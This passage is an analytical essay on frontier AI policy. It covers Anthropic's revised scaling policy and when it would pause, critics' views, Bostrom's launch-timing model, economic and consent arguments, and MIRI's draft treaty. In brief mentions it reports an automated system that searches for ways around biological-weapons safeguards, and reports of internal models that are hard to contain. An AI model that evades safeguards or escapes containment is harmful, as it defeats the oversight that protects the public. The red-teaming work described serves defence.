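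Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of published document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that the company calls "not hard commitments" but intends to grade itself on publicly. The company also says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it is failing to meet it.

Anthropic has met some of these goals. By April it had launched its security research projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. The target was for the system to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of meeting this goal when it set it, so the Roadmap includes at least one goal that wasn't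 easy, but the company both chose the goal and judged the result.

The other document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and it must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

The policy also has special rules for relative risk, which Anthropic calls marginal risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry's systems pose a high absolute risk but goes ahead partly because rivals would do so anyway, it must describe what it knows about those rivals, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive's approval of the report is not enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors,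 must also approve it.

Anthropic writes the reports itself and must get an outside review only if a report both covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and omits information a safety researcher would need. It has arranged some reviews anyway. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose any removals.

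### When Anthropic would still delay

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which now means models that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at reasonable cost, but it doesn't promise to delay for it.

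Both situations are narrow, because one close competitor rules out the first and one careless competitor rules out the second. Anthropic also has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which those companies keep secret.

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since, partly in answer to such criticism. The April amendments gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. The same version reduced one internal check by requiring Anthropic to show the full Risk Reports to only 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance were previously entitled to see them.

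In November the first situation came closer. Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automating AI research. It based this on its rate of progress and what it expected of future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and notes that a day earlier the company had judged its newest released model to be below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Even if a highly capable model is now imminent, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that nobody else was close. It could hardly have such evidence while OpenAI is also automating its research.

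Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the company's recent steps voluntary and unilateral.

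This counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never stop without a binding promise. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. It is too early to say whether this pause qualifies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem to expect the pause to cost the company much.

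### Karnofsky's defence of the change

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the new policy the following month. When it came out, he published a long personal defence of it. He wrote that he wished the first RSP had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic would pause alone.

Karnofsky's most practical complaint was that the old policy would soon require security that Anthropic could not plausibly achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the highest thresholds within two years, and most people took the policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its models from state-backed hackers. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable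 states is "currently not possible".

He thought this also made the company's risk assessments less honest. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to stop, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't, or to interpret the safeguard requirements more leniently. He expected people to describe the risks more frankly in a report that would not force the company to stop.

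Karnofsky also objects to rigid promises because he wants companies to get as much safety as they can for each unit of commercial pain. A company that makes a promise years ahead may later have to spend heavily on something that barely reduces the risk, and he fears that the resulting backlash would discredit safety work in general. But he thinks promises can work when the target is ambitious and achievable. He credits the old RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, work that required cooperation from many teams with other priorities.

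He also doubts that a company could use a pause to convince anyone of the danger. Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make such weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He wrote that a pause would have made the company "look deluded and over-alarmist" while helping its rivals raise money and hire. He thinks the leader in a race can propose a draw more credibly than a company that has dropped out.

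Some people outside Anthropic agreed with him. Davidad, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have been small steps towards an international agreement, but that this was no longer plausible by 2026. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to like it more, concluding that openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one the company would not follow, or using the old exception and having to argue that its extra risk was small.

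The argument about honesty is persuasive, but the new policy creates a similar temptation. Anthropic has to delay if it is well ahead or if its competitors are all careful, so it has an incentive to conclude that at least one competitor is close behind and at least one is careless. Outsiders will find those conclusions harder to check than a claim about Anthropic's own models.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

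Few critics thought Anthropic should stop just because its old policy required it. Habryka of LessWrong called that policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company responsible for breaking a promise. He recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Some had said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

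These are one person's memories of private conversations, but there is also written evidence. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger now says he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks critics have taken that exchange out of context. But he concedes that much of the early text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the promises sound far more ironclad than they were. He says this showed poor judgement, including his own.

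The old policy offers evidence for both sides. It had an exception for rivals, and Anthropic could amend it. But the company repeatedly called it a commitment, and Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that the policy was binding.

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had a model that would have forced it to stop. But he argued that a company can be right to break a promise and still have to accept the consequences of having made it. People had relied on the RSP when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom he quotes, added that the company and its staff had used it to argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas disputed this, saying that the early RSP was meant to make such regulation more likely.

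Mowshowitz worries more broadly that Anthropic's next promise will be less credible. He thinks the company should now say that it "intends" to do things, not that it is "committed" to them. This is awkward for a company that wants rivals to slow down together, because each of them would have to believe the others' promises.

Karnofsky also has a personal stake, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. One commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned the money involved. This stake is a reason to check his claims carefully, though many of his arguments don't depend on trusting him.

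### What other developers promise about rivals

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend partly on what rivals do. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is stricter than Anthropic's old exception because the rival must already have released its system. When OpenAI released Astra under this framework, it justified the decision by the quality of its safeguards, not by what rivals had done.

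Google DeepMind's February 2025 version is closer to Anthropic's current policy. In it, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless all the relevant developers used them. It warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic moved towards this position a year later, when it separated its own plans from its advice to the industry.

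OpenAI made a very different promise about rivals in its 2018 charter. The company was concerned that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

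OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to success, and to help it instead, also follows from thinking about relative risk. A second careful project would mostly add pressure, so its staff would do more good by helping the first. But OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was both ahead of it and trustworthy, and it has strong commercial reasons not to. It has never stopped competing to help a rival, and it has recently proposed that all the leading companies accept limits together.

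### Who counts as the careful one

Almost any developer can use the relative-risk argument. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk that later became public in court, Sam Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year with several others. Amodei and some of his colleagues later left to found Anthropic, which they hoped would be more careful than OpenAI. Each new company gave the existing ones another competitor to worry about.

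Developers cannot all be the most careful, but one of average caution could still reduce the total risk if it took customers and researchers from a reckless one. Whether it does depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. One of Karnofsky's readers also objected that a company's caution can change. The reader saw little reason to keep calling a company cautious if it matches the speed of an incautious one to keep up.

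Outside reviewers can help with part of this problem. METR could disagree with Anthropic because it had access to the company's private data. But to compare Anthropic's risk with that of its competitors, a reviewer would need similar access to those companies, and would still have to guess what they would do if Anthropic left the field.

A developer can also pass the test while putting everyone in great danger. In the example at the start of this section, the careful company leaves the world with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The danger might also grow unnoticed, because each increase in risk looks small if every developer compares its next model with the riskiest one that others have already built. Chris Painter of METR was concerned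 that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up slowly without ever alarming anyone.

Supporters of the relative measure reply that one company cannot remove risks that others create, but should be open about them and press for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic's policy requires it to admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning called for. That criticism has had less force since Amodei began calling for laws to slow the whole industry. But some people object to the measure itself. They think it is wrong for a company to impose a serious risk of extinction on everyone, even if a rival would otherwise impose a larger one.

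The argument also gives a company no obvious point at which to leave the race. The journalist Garrison Lovely warned that a company that believes its participation makes the race better "can never decide not to race". Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that someone could more than he argues for it. Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has listed them in a private document. He may publish a version, which outsiders could use to check the company's decisions.

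## The view that waiting costs lives and moderate odds can be enough

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence that went well might find cures for both. Someone who gives these deaths full weight may want a developer to accept a serious risk of catastrophe even if it has no rivals, whereas most of the arguments so far treat delay as harmful only because a rival might use the time.

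The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience, has worked this argument out in detail. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates which launch date would give people now alive the most and best years of life, leaving out future generations. Bostrom thinks this approach may be one part of a complicated morality and is worth examining separately, but he does not claim that it is the right way to decide overall.

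### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds it brings many healthy years. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, but the disease continues in the meantime. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead, which Bostrom finds misleading because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe.

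Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries today. About 0.07 percent of them die each year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the system now would kill everyone with probability *x*, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

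Bostrom says it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk acceptable on this basis, because the calculation ignores almost everything except the average. He notes that *x* could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the same arithmetic would then favour killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The commenter thought risking extinction was even worse, since the survivors of the massacre could at least have descendants. Bostrom replied that many people object to such unequal outcomes, and that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same.

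### The best time to launch

Developers can also wait and make the system safer, so Bostrom asks when they should launch it. He assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die at the ordinary rate. The best launch date maximizes people's expected remaining years of life, including those before launch.

Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If safety work removes a fraction *g* of the risk each year, the continuous rate of progress is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The best delay in years is then

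*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

Suppose the risk is now 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Then *r* is 0.105, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or about 2.68, and its logarithm is 0.987. Dividing by 0.105 gives a delay of 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. A person's life expectancy is about 910 years with this delay, compared with 700 for an immediate launch and 40 if nobody ever launches.

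The wait ends there because waiting longer would do more harm than good. One more year of safety work would cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, raising the chance of success from 81 percent to about 83 percent. That is a relative increase of about 2.3 percent, but 2.5 percent of the people waiting would die during that year.

Some of Bostrom's other results for this model are below.

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 99% risk today |
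|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 15.9 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 4.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8.2 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years | Wait 2.0 years |

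A higher starting risk lengthens the wait, but it does not change the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile. That threshold depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. It is about 3 percent if the risk falls by half each year, 19 percent if it falls by a tenth, and 69 percent if it falls by a hundredth. Slower progress therefore justifies launching at a higher risk, because people gain less by waiting.

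This argument depends heavily on the assumption of steady progress. Nesov's comparison with a secret key, from the 2008 debate, implies instead that years of good work barely reduce the risk until the problem is almost solved. If so, a slow start is weak evidence of how much a longer wait would eventually achieve.

The assumed death rate also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of 8 billion people, but his model has 2.5 percent of people dying every year. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. If the death rate stayed at 0.8 percent, the formula would give a wait of about 20 years in the example above, and a launch at about 6 percent risk. The correct wait would be between 9 and 20 years, because the people now alive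 would die at a rising rate as they aged.

### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Many people value benefits now more than benefits in the distant future. If each year counts 3 percent less than the one before, the wait in the example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. It rises because most of the 1,400 years lie so far ahead that they lose nearly all their value, while the years that a failed launch would destroy keep most of theirs.

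The effect reverses if life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer, because impatient people then want the better life to begin sooner. When Bostrom assumes that life after launch is twice as good and keeps the 3 percent discount rate, the wait falls to 6.7 years. A 5 percent rate shortens it further, to 5.7 years.

Aversion to risk lengthens the wait. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula in which the value of a life rises more slowly than its length, and he takes the strength of the effect from studies in health economics. Under his middle setting, a life twice as long is worth only about 1.67 times as much, so a person would refuse the coin toss. But 1,400 years are still worth about 14 times as much as 40, which is enough to justify big risks. With this much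 risk aversion added to the discount and the better life, the wait in the example is 8.4 years.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the example, the formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to wait only about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. People who are sick, poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Many ethicists think society should give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch.

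One could object that the young have the stronger claim because the old have already had a full life. Bostrom thinks this intuition confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which a successful superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so they still valued their time highly. But the study only asked about trade-offs within the patients' own lives, so it doesn't show what risks they would impose on their grandchildren.

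### Building quickly and pausing late

Bostrom thinks safety research will progress at a moderate speed until a system capable of superintelligence exists, very fast for a few months once researchers can study that system, and more slowly after they have solved the easier problems. This pattern favours a pause after the system is built and before its full launch.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, by which time the risk has fallen to about 20 percent. If the developers could choose how fast to build, they should build it immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. They would accept the higher risk to prevent five years of ordinary deaths. Bostrom sums up this advice to build quickly and then pause before launching as "swift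 to harbor, slow to berth".

He also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, good results let developers launch about two years sooner, at a slightly higher average risk. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

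The plan also depends on developers being able to control the finished system while they study it. The break-in at Hugging Face, and employees' reports of internal models that are hard to contain, cast doubt on whether they can. Competition is another obstacle. Bostrom himself observes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, less than the 1.3-year pause in this scenario, so a company that built the system as he advises might then be unable to pause for that long.

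Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But many of his scenarios favour building the system sooner than it would otherwise arrive, so Häggström's reading is understandable.

### Whether to count people who do not exist yet

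Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion two decades earlier. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes about 10 trillion stars, each able to support 10 billion people. On these figures, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed.

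Bostrom argued that this supports safety, even though it looks like an argument for haste. A delay would lose a few years of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction would lose all of it. If that future lasted a billion years and every year were equally valuable, 1 percent of it would be 10 million years. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Bostrom concluded that such a person should make reducing this risk their first, second, third and fourth priority.

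The two papers do not contradict each other, because one considers everyone who might ever live and the other considers only people alive now. A delay of 50 years is trivial for a civilisation that might last a billion years, but it is most of a lifetime for someone alive now. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people who care only about existing individuals would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age, and that this should lead them to emphasise speed. The 2026 paper quantifies that trade-off.

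Habryka of LessWrong objected that the narrower view is not a reasonable basis for society's decisions. He compared it to the outlook of someone who does not mind killing others to survive. He also pointed out that, under this view, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's existence on even a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on the distant future, so their behaviour fits this view better than one that counts all possible people equally. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any.

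Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This suggests Habryka may overestimate how much weight the public gives to the distant future. But even a modest concern for future people would change Bostrom's results substantially. One commenter reran his model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 to about 6 percent. In every case in the table above that begins with an immediate launch, the best choice became a delay of at least four years.

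The result changes so much because waiting somewhat past the best date harms people now alive relatively little. In the earlier example with a 50 percent starting risk, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 lowers life expectancy by about a tenth but cuts the risk at launch by two-thirds. So a person can reject an early launch without accepting the 2003 calculation.

Existing people may also care about more than how long they themselves live. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, says they may want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answers that younger people who would hurry for their parents' sake may balance out grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake. He agrees that the wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis, which he has not yet done.

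### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept to become richer. He supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of causing human extinction. He calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to find out which assumptions matter.

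In his model, society should continue as long as the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, relative to consumption, is less than the growth rate. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. At the start, a 1 percent yearly risk is therefore an expected loss equal to 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption, and they should stop when it reaches ten times their consumption.

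How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under a common assumption called log utility, every doubling of consumption is equally good. With a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, people should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the cost at the start is 12 percent, and they should not use the AI. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, then at a 1 percent yearly risk they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent. Under this assumption, even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount to a person's well-being.

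Longer lives change this result because extra years do not lose value the way extra money does. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* quotes Jones as saying that cutting mortality in half raises the acceptable risk from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that the case for taking large risks depends mainly on AI making people live much longer, and much less on its making them rich.

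Future generations do not change Jones's answer as they change Bostrom's. Jones's model includes everyone who will ever live, but their number cancels out because they share in both the higher income and the danger. This depends on the assumption that people can get the extra growth only by running the risk, whereas in *Astronomical Waste*, later generations still receive the benefits if the present generation waits. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of pausing to Jones's model. In August 2025, Houlden corrected a coding error and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

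Jones also considers who makes the decision. Poor people gain more from an extra thousand dollars than rich people do, so they might reasonably accept more risk. But the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate far more risk than the average person, whatever their income.

### Other ways to save the same people

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares reject the claim that delay leads to more deaths, because they expect superintelligence to kill "exactly the same people" if developers rush. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would put their families in severe danger for a chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families. Bostrom answers a similar complaint by saying that a patient considering surgery can use an analysis of the risks without letting the analyst decide. This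 justifies doing the analysis, but surgery endangers only the patient who agrees to it, so the comparison doesn't show that developers have a right to decide for everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that there are safer ways to help. Researchers can develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, and AI built for narrow medical tasks can speed up their work. People dying now could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress in these areas would justify a longer wait. But he points out that research on ageing has been slow, that new treatments need long trials, and that very few people have chosen brain preservation even though existing methods may be good enough.

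In Bostrom's model, if medicine doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best delay in the 50 percent example would rise from 9.4 to about 15 years, and the risk at launch would fall to 10 percent. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A commenter called this a large gap in an otherwise thorough paper, and Bostrom conceded that he had no numbers to offer.

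The benefits of superintelligence are speculative too. Bostrom considers a life expectancy of 1,400 years a conservative estimate, since it assumes that people would still die from accidents and the other causes that kill the young today. But nobody has shown that ageing can be cured, and he also gives results for a smaller gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching it immediately rather than never would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 33 percent, or below 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Assuming the smaller gain also has a large effect on the best time to launch. If the risk started at 50 percent and fell by a tenth each year, and quality of life did not improve, the best delay would be about 20 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent.

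The model also assumes that everyone benefits. If only a few thousand billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average lifespan would hardly rise. The model treats death as the worst outcome, though one commenter feared that the owners of an obedient superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. On the other side, Bostrom mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

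### The dangers of delay

Besides ageing and disease, waiting exposes people to the risk of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Either could kill a large part of the population before superintelligence arrives, even if humanity eventually recovered. An extra 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe each year would shorten the best delay in the 50 percent example from 9.4 years to about 7.

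Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. AI work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or let a temporary measure become permanent. He thinks the least troublesome pause would be one where the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up.

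A critic in the comments replied that several of these describe a pause that fails. A successful pause, in the critic's view, would also limit progress in chips and algorithms, and would end once there was agreement that it was safe to continue. The critic added that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a worldwide dictatorship, and thought large data centres would be no harder to control. This answers the claim that a pause must backfire, but a government deciding whether to try one still has to consider the chance that it will fail. Bostrom's calculations cannot settle that decision, because they assume that someone can choose the launch date.

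## The view that no one should build superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent

Bostrom calculates which launch date would serve people best, but his calculations don't settle who may choose it. In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures proposed taking that choice away from developers. They signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangers from advanced technology. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control of the result, and until the public strongly supports it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included Prince Harry; Hinton, one of the scientists whose work on neural networks led to modern AI; and Steve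 Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. By July 2026 more than 71,000 people had signed.

All the rules described so far let a developer go ahead on its own judgement. Under the Statement, it would first have to show its evidence to scientists outside the company and persuade them. Dai doubted that a small team working in secret could ever check its design thoroughly, and this condition would at least bring in more people to look for mistakes.

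On this view, even a safe superintelligence would need public consent. The signatories' concerns include people losing their freedom and dignity and becoming economically obsolete. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly might still put everyone else out of work, and the public could refuse it for that reason.

Scientific consensus and public consent also address different questions. Scientists might all agree that a launch carried a 5 percent risk of extinction, but they have no special authority to decide whether that risk is acceptable. The Statement leaves that kind of decision to the public. It does not specify which public, how to measure its support, or how many scientists make a broad consensus. This vagueness probably made it easier for people as different as Hinton and Bannon to sign, but it leaves most of the hard choices to lawmakers.

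### The argument from consent

When it announced the Statement, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". The moral argument behind this complaint is that it is wrong to expose others to a serious risk of death without their agreement, even for a likely benefit. The patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison can refuse the operation, but a developer that launches a superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, including people who would refuse it.

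This principle would make ordinary life impossible if it applied to every risk, because almost anything a person does carries some small risk for others. Airlines fly over cities without asking the residents, and governments approve power stations and vaccination programmes that some people oppose. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who works on risk, proposed that everyone starts with a right not to be put at risk by others, but that others may still do so if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People who live under a flight path, for example, put up with a little danger from other people's flights and expose others to a little danger when they fly themselves.

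Air travel passes this test easily. The risk to any one resident is tiny, most people benefit from aviation in some way, and after a crash investigators can find the cause and the airline can compensate the victims. A nuclear power station is a harder case, because its neighbours bear more of the risk than its distant customers do. Governments therefore require the operator to satisfy a regulator, which can shut the station down. The neighbours can also campaign against it or, at some cost, move away.

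Vaccination is the closest parallel to the case for superintelligence. A vaccination programme that saves thousands of people may kill a few through rare reactions. Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that such policies can be fair to each person if they improve everyone's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. If Bostrom is right that launching superintelligence would raise everyone's life expectancy, the same reasoning seems to allow doing so without anyone's consent.

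Regulators know roughly how dangerous a vaccine is because volunteers have already taken it in trials, but developers have no such evidence for superintelligence. Older people also gain more from an early launch than younger people do, so any launch date favours some people over others. And people cannot opt out of a superintelligence as they can with most vaccination programmes.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. They call accepting such a risk "wholly inconsistent" with how society treats other risks. Nuclear safety rules, for example, guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Experts disagree about the 10 percent figure. In a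 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The comparison with nuclear power would still hold if the true risk were 1 percent, but it leaves out the benefits, which are also much smaller for nuclear power than for superintelligence.

Requiring public consent also raises problems. If every person had to agree, one refusal among eight billion people would block superintelligence. The Statement avoids this by requiring strong public support instead, but a majority cannot consent on behalf of the minority it puts in danger. Democracies do make such decisions, for instance when they go to war, but the losing side can still try to reverse them through votes and courts. That may not be possible after a superintelligence is launched. It is also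 hard to see how a majority in one country could consent to a risk on behalf of people in all the others.

A refusal also affects people who did not agree to it. A dying person might gladly accept a 10 percent risk for a chance of a cure, and would lose that chance because other people voted no. Defenders of consent can reply that nobody has a right to a cure that requires endangering everyone else. This reply depends on the idea that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Most people believe this in everyday life, but a calculation that only adds up expected years of life leaves it out.

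### MIRI's draft agreement

The Statement does not explain how governments would enforce a prohibition. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an international agreement for enforcing one. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and be the first members of its governing council.

The agreement would limit the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

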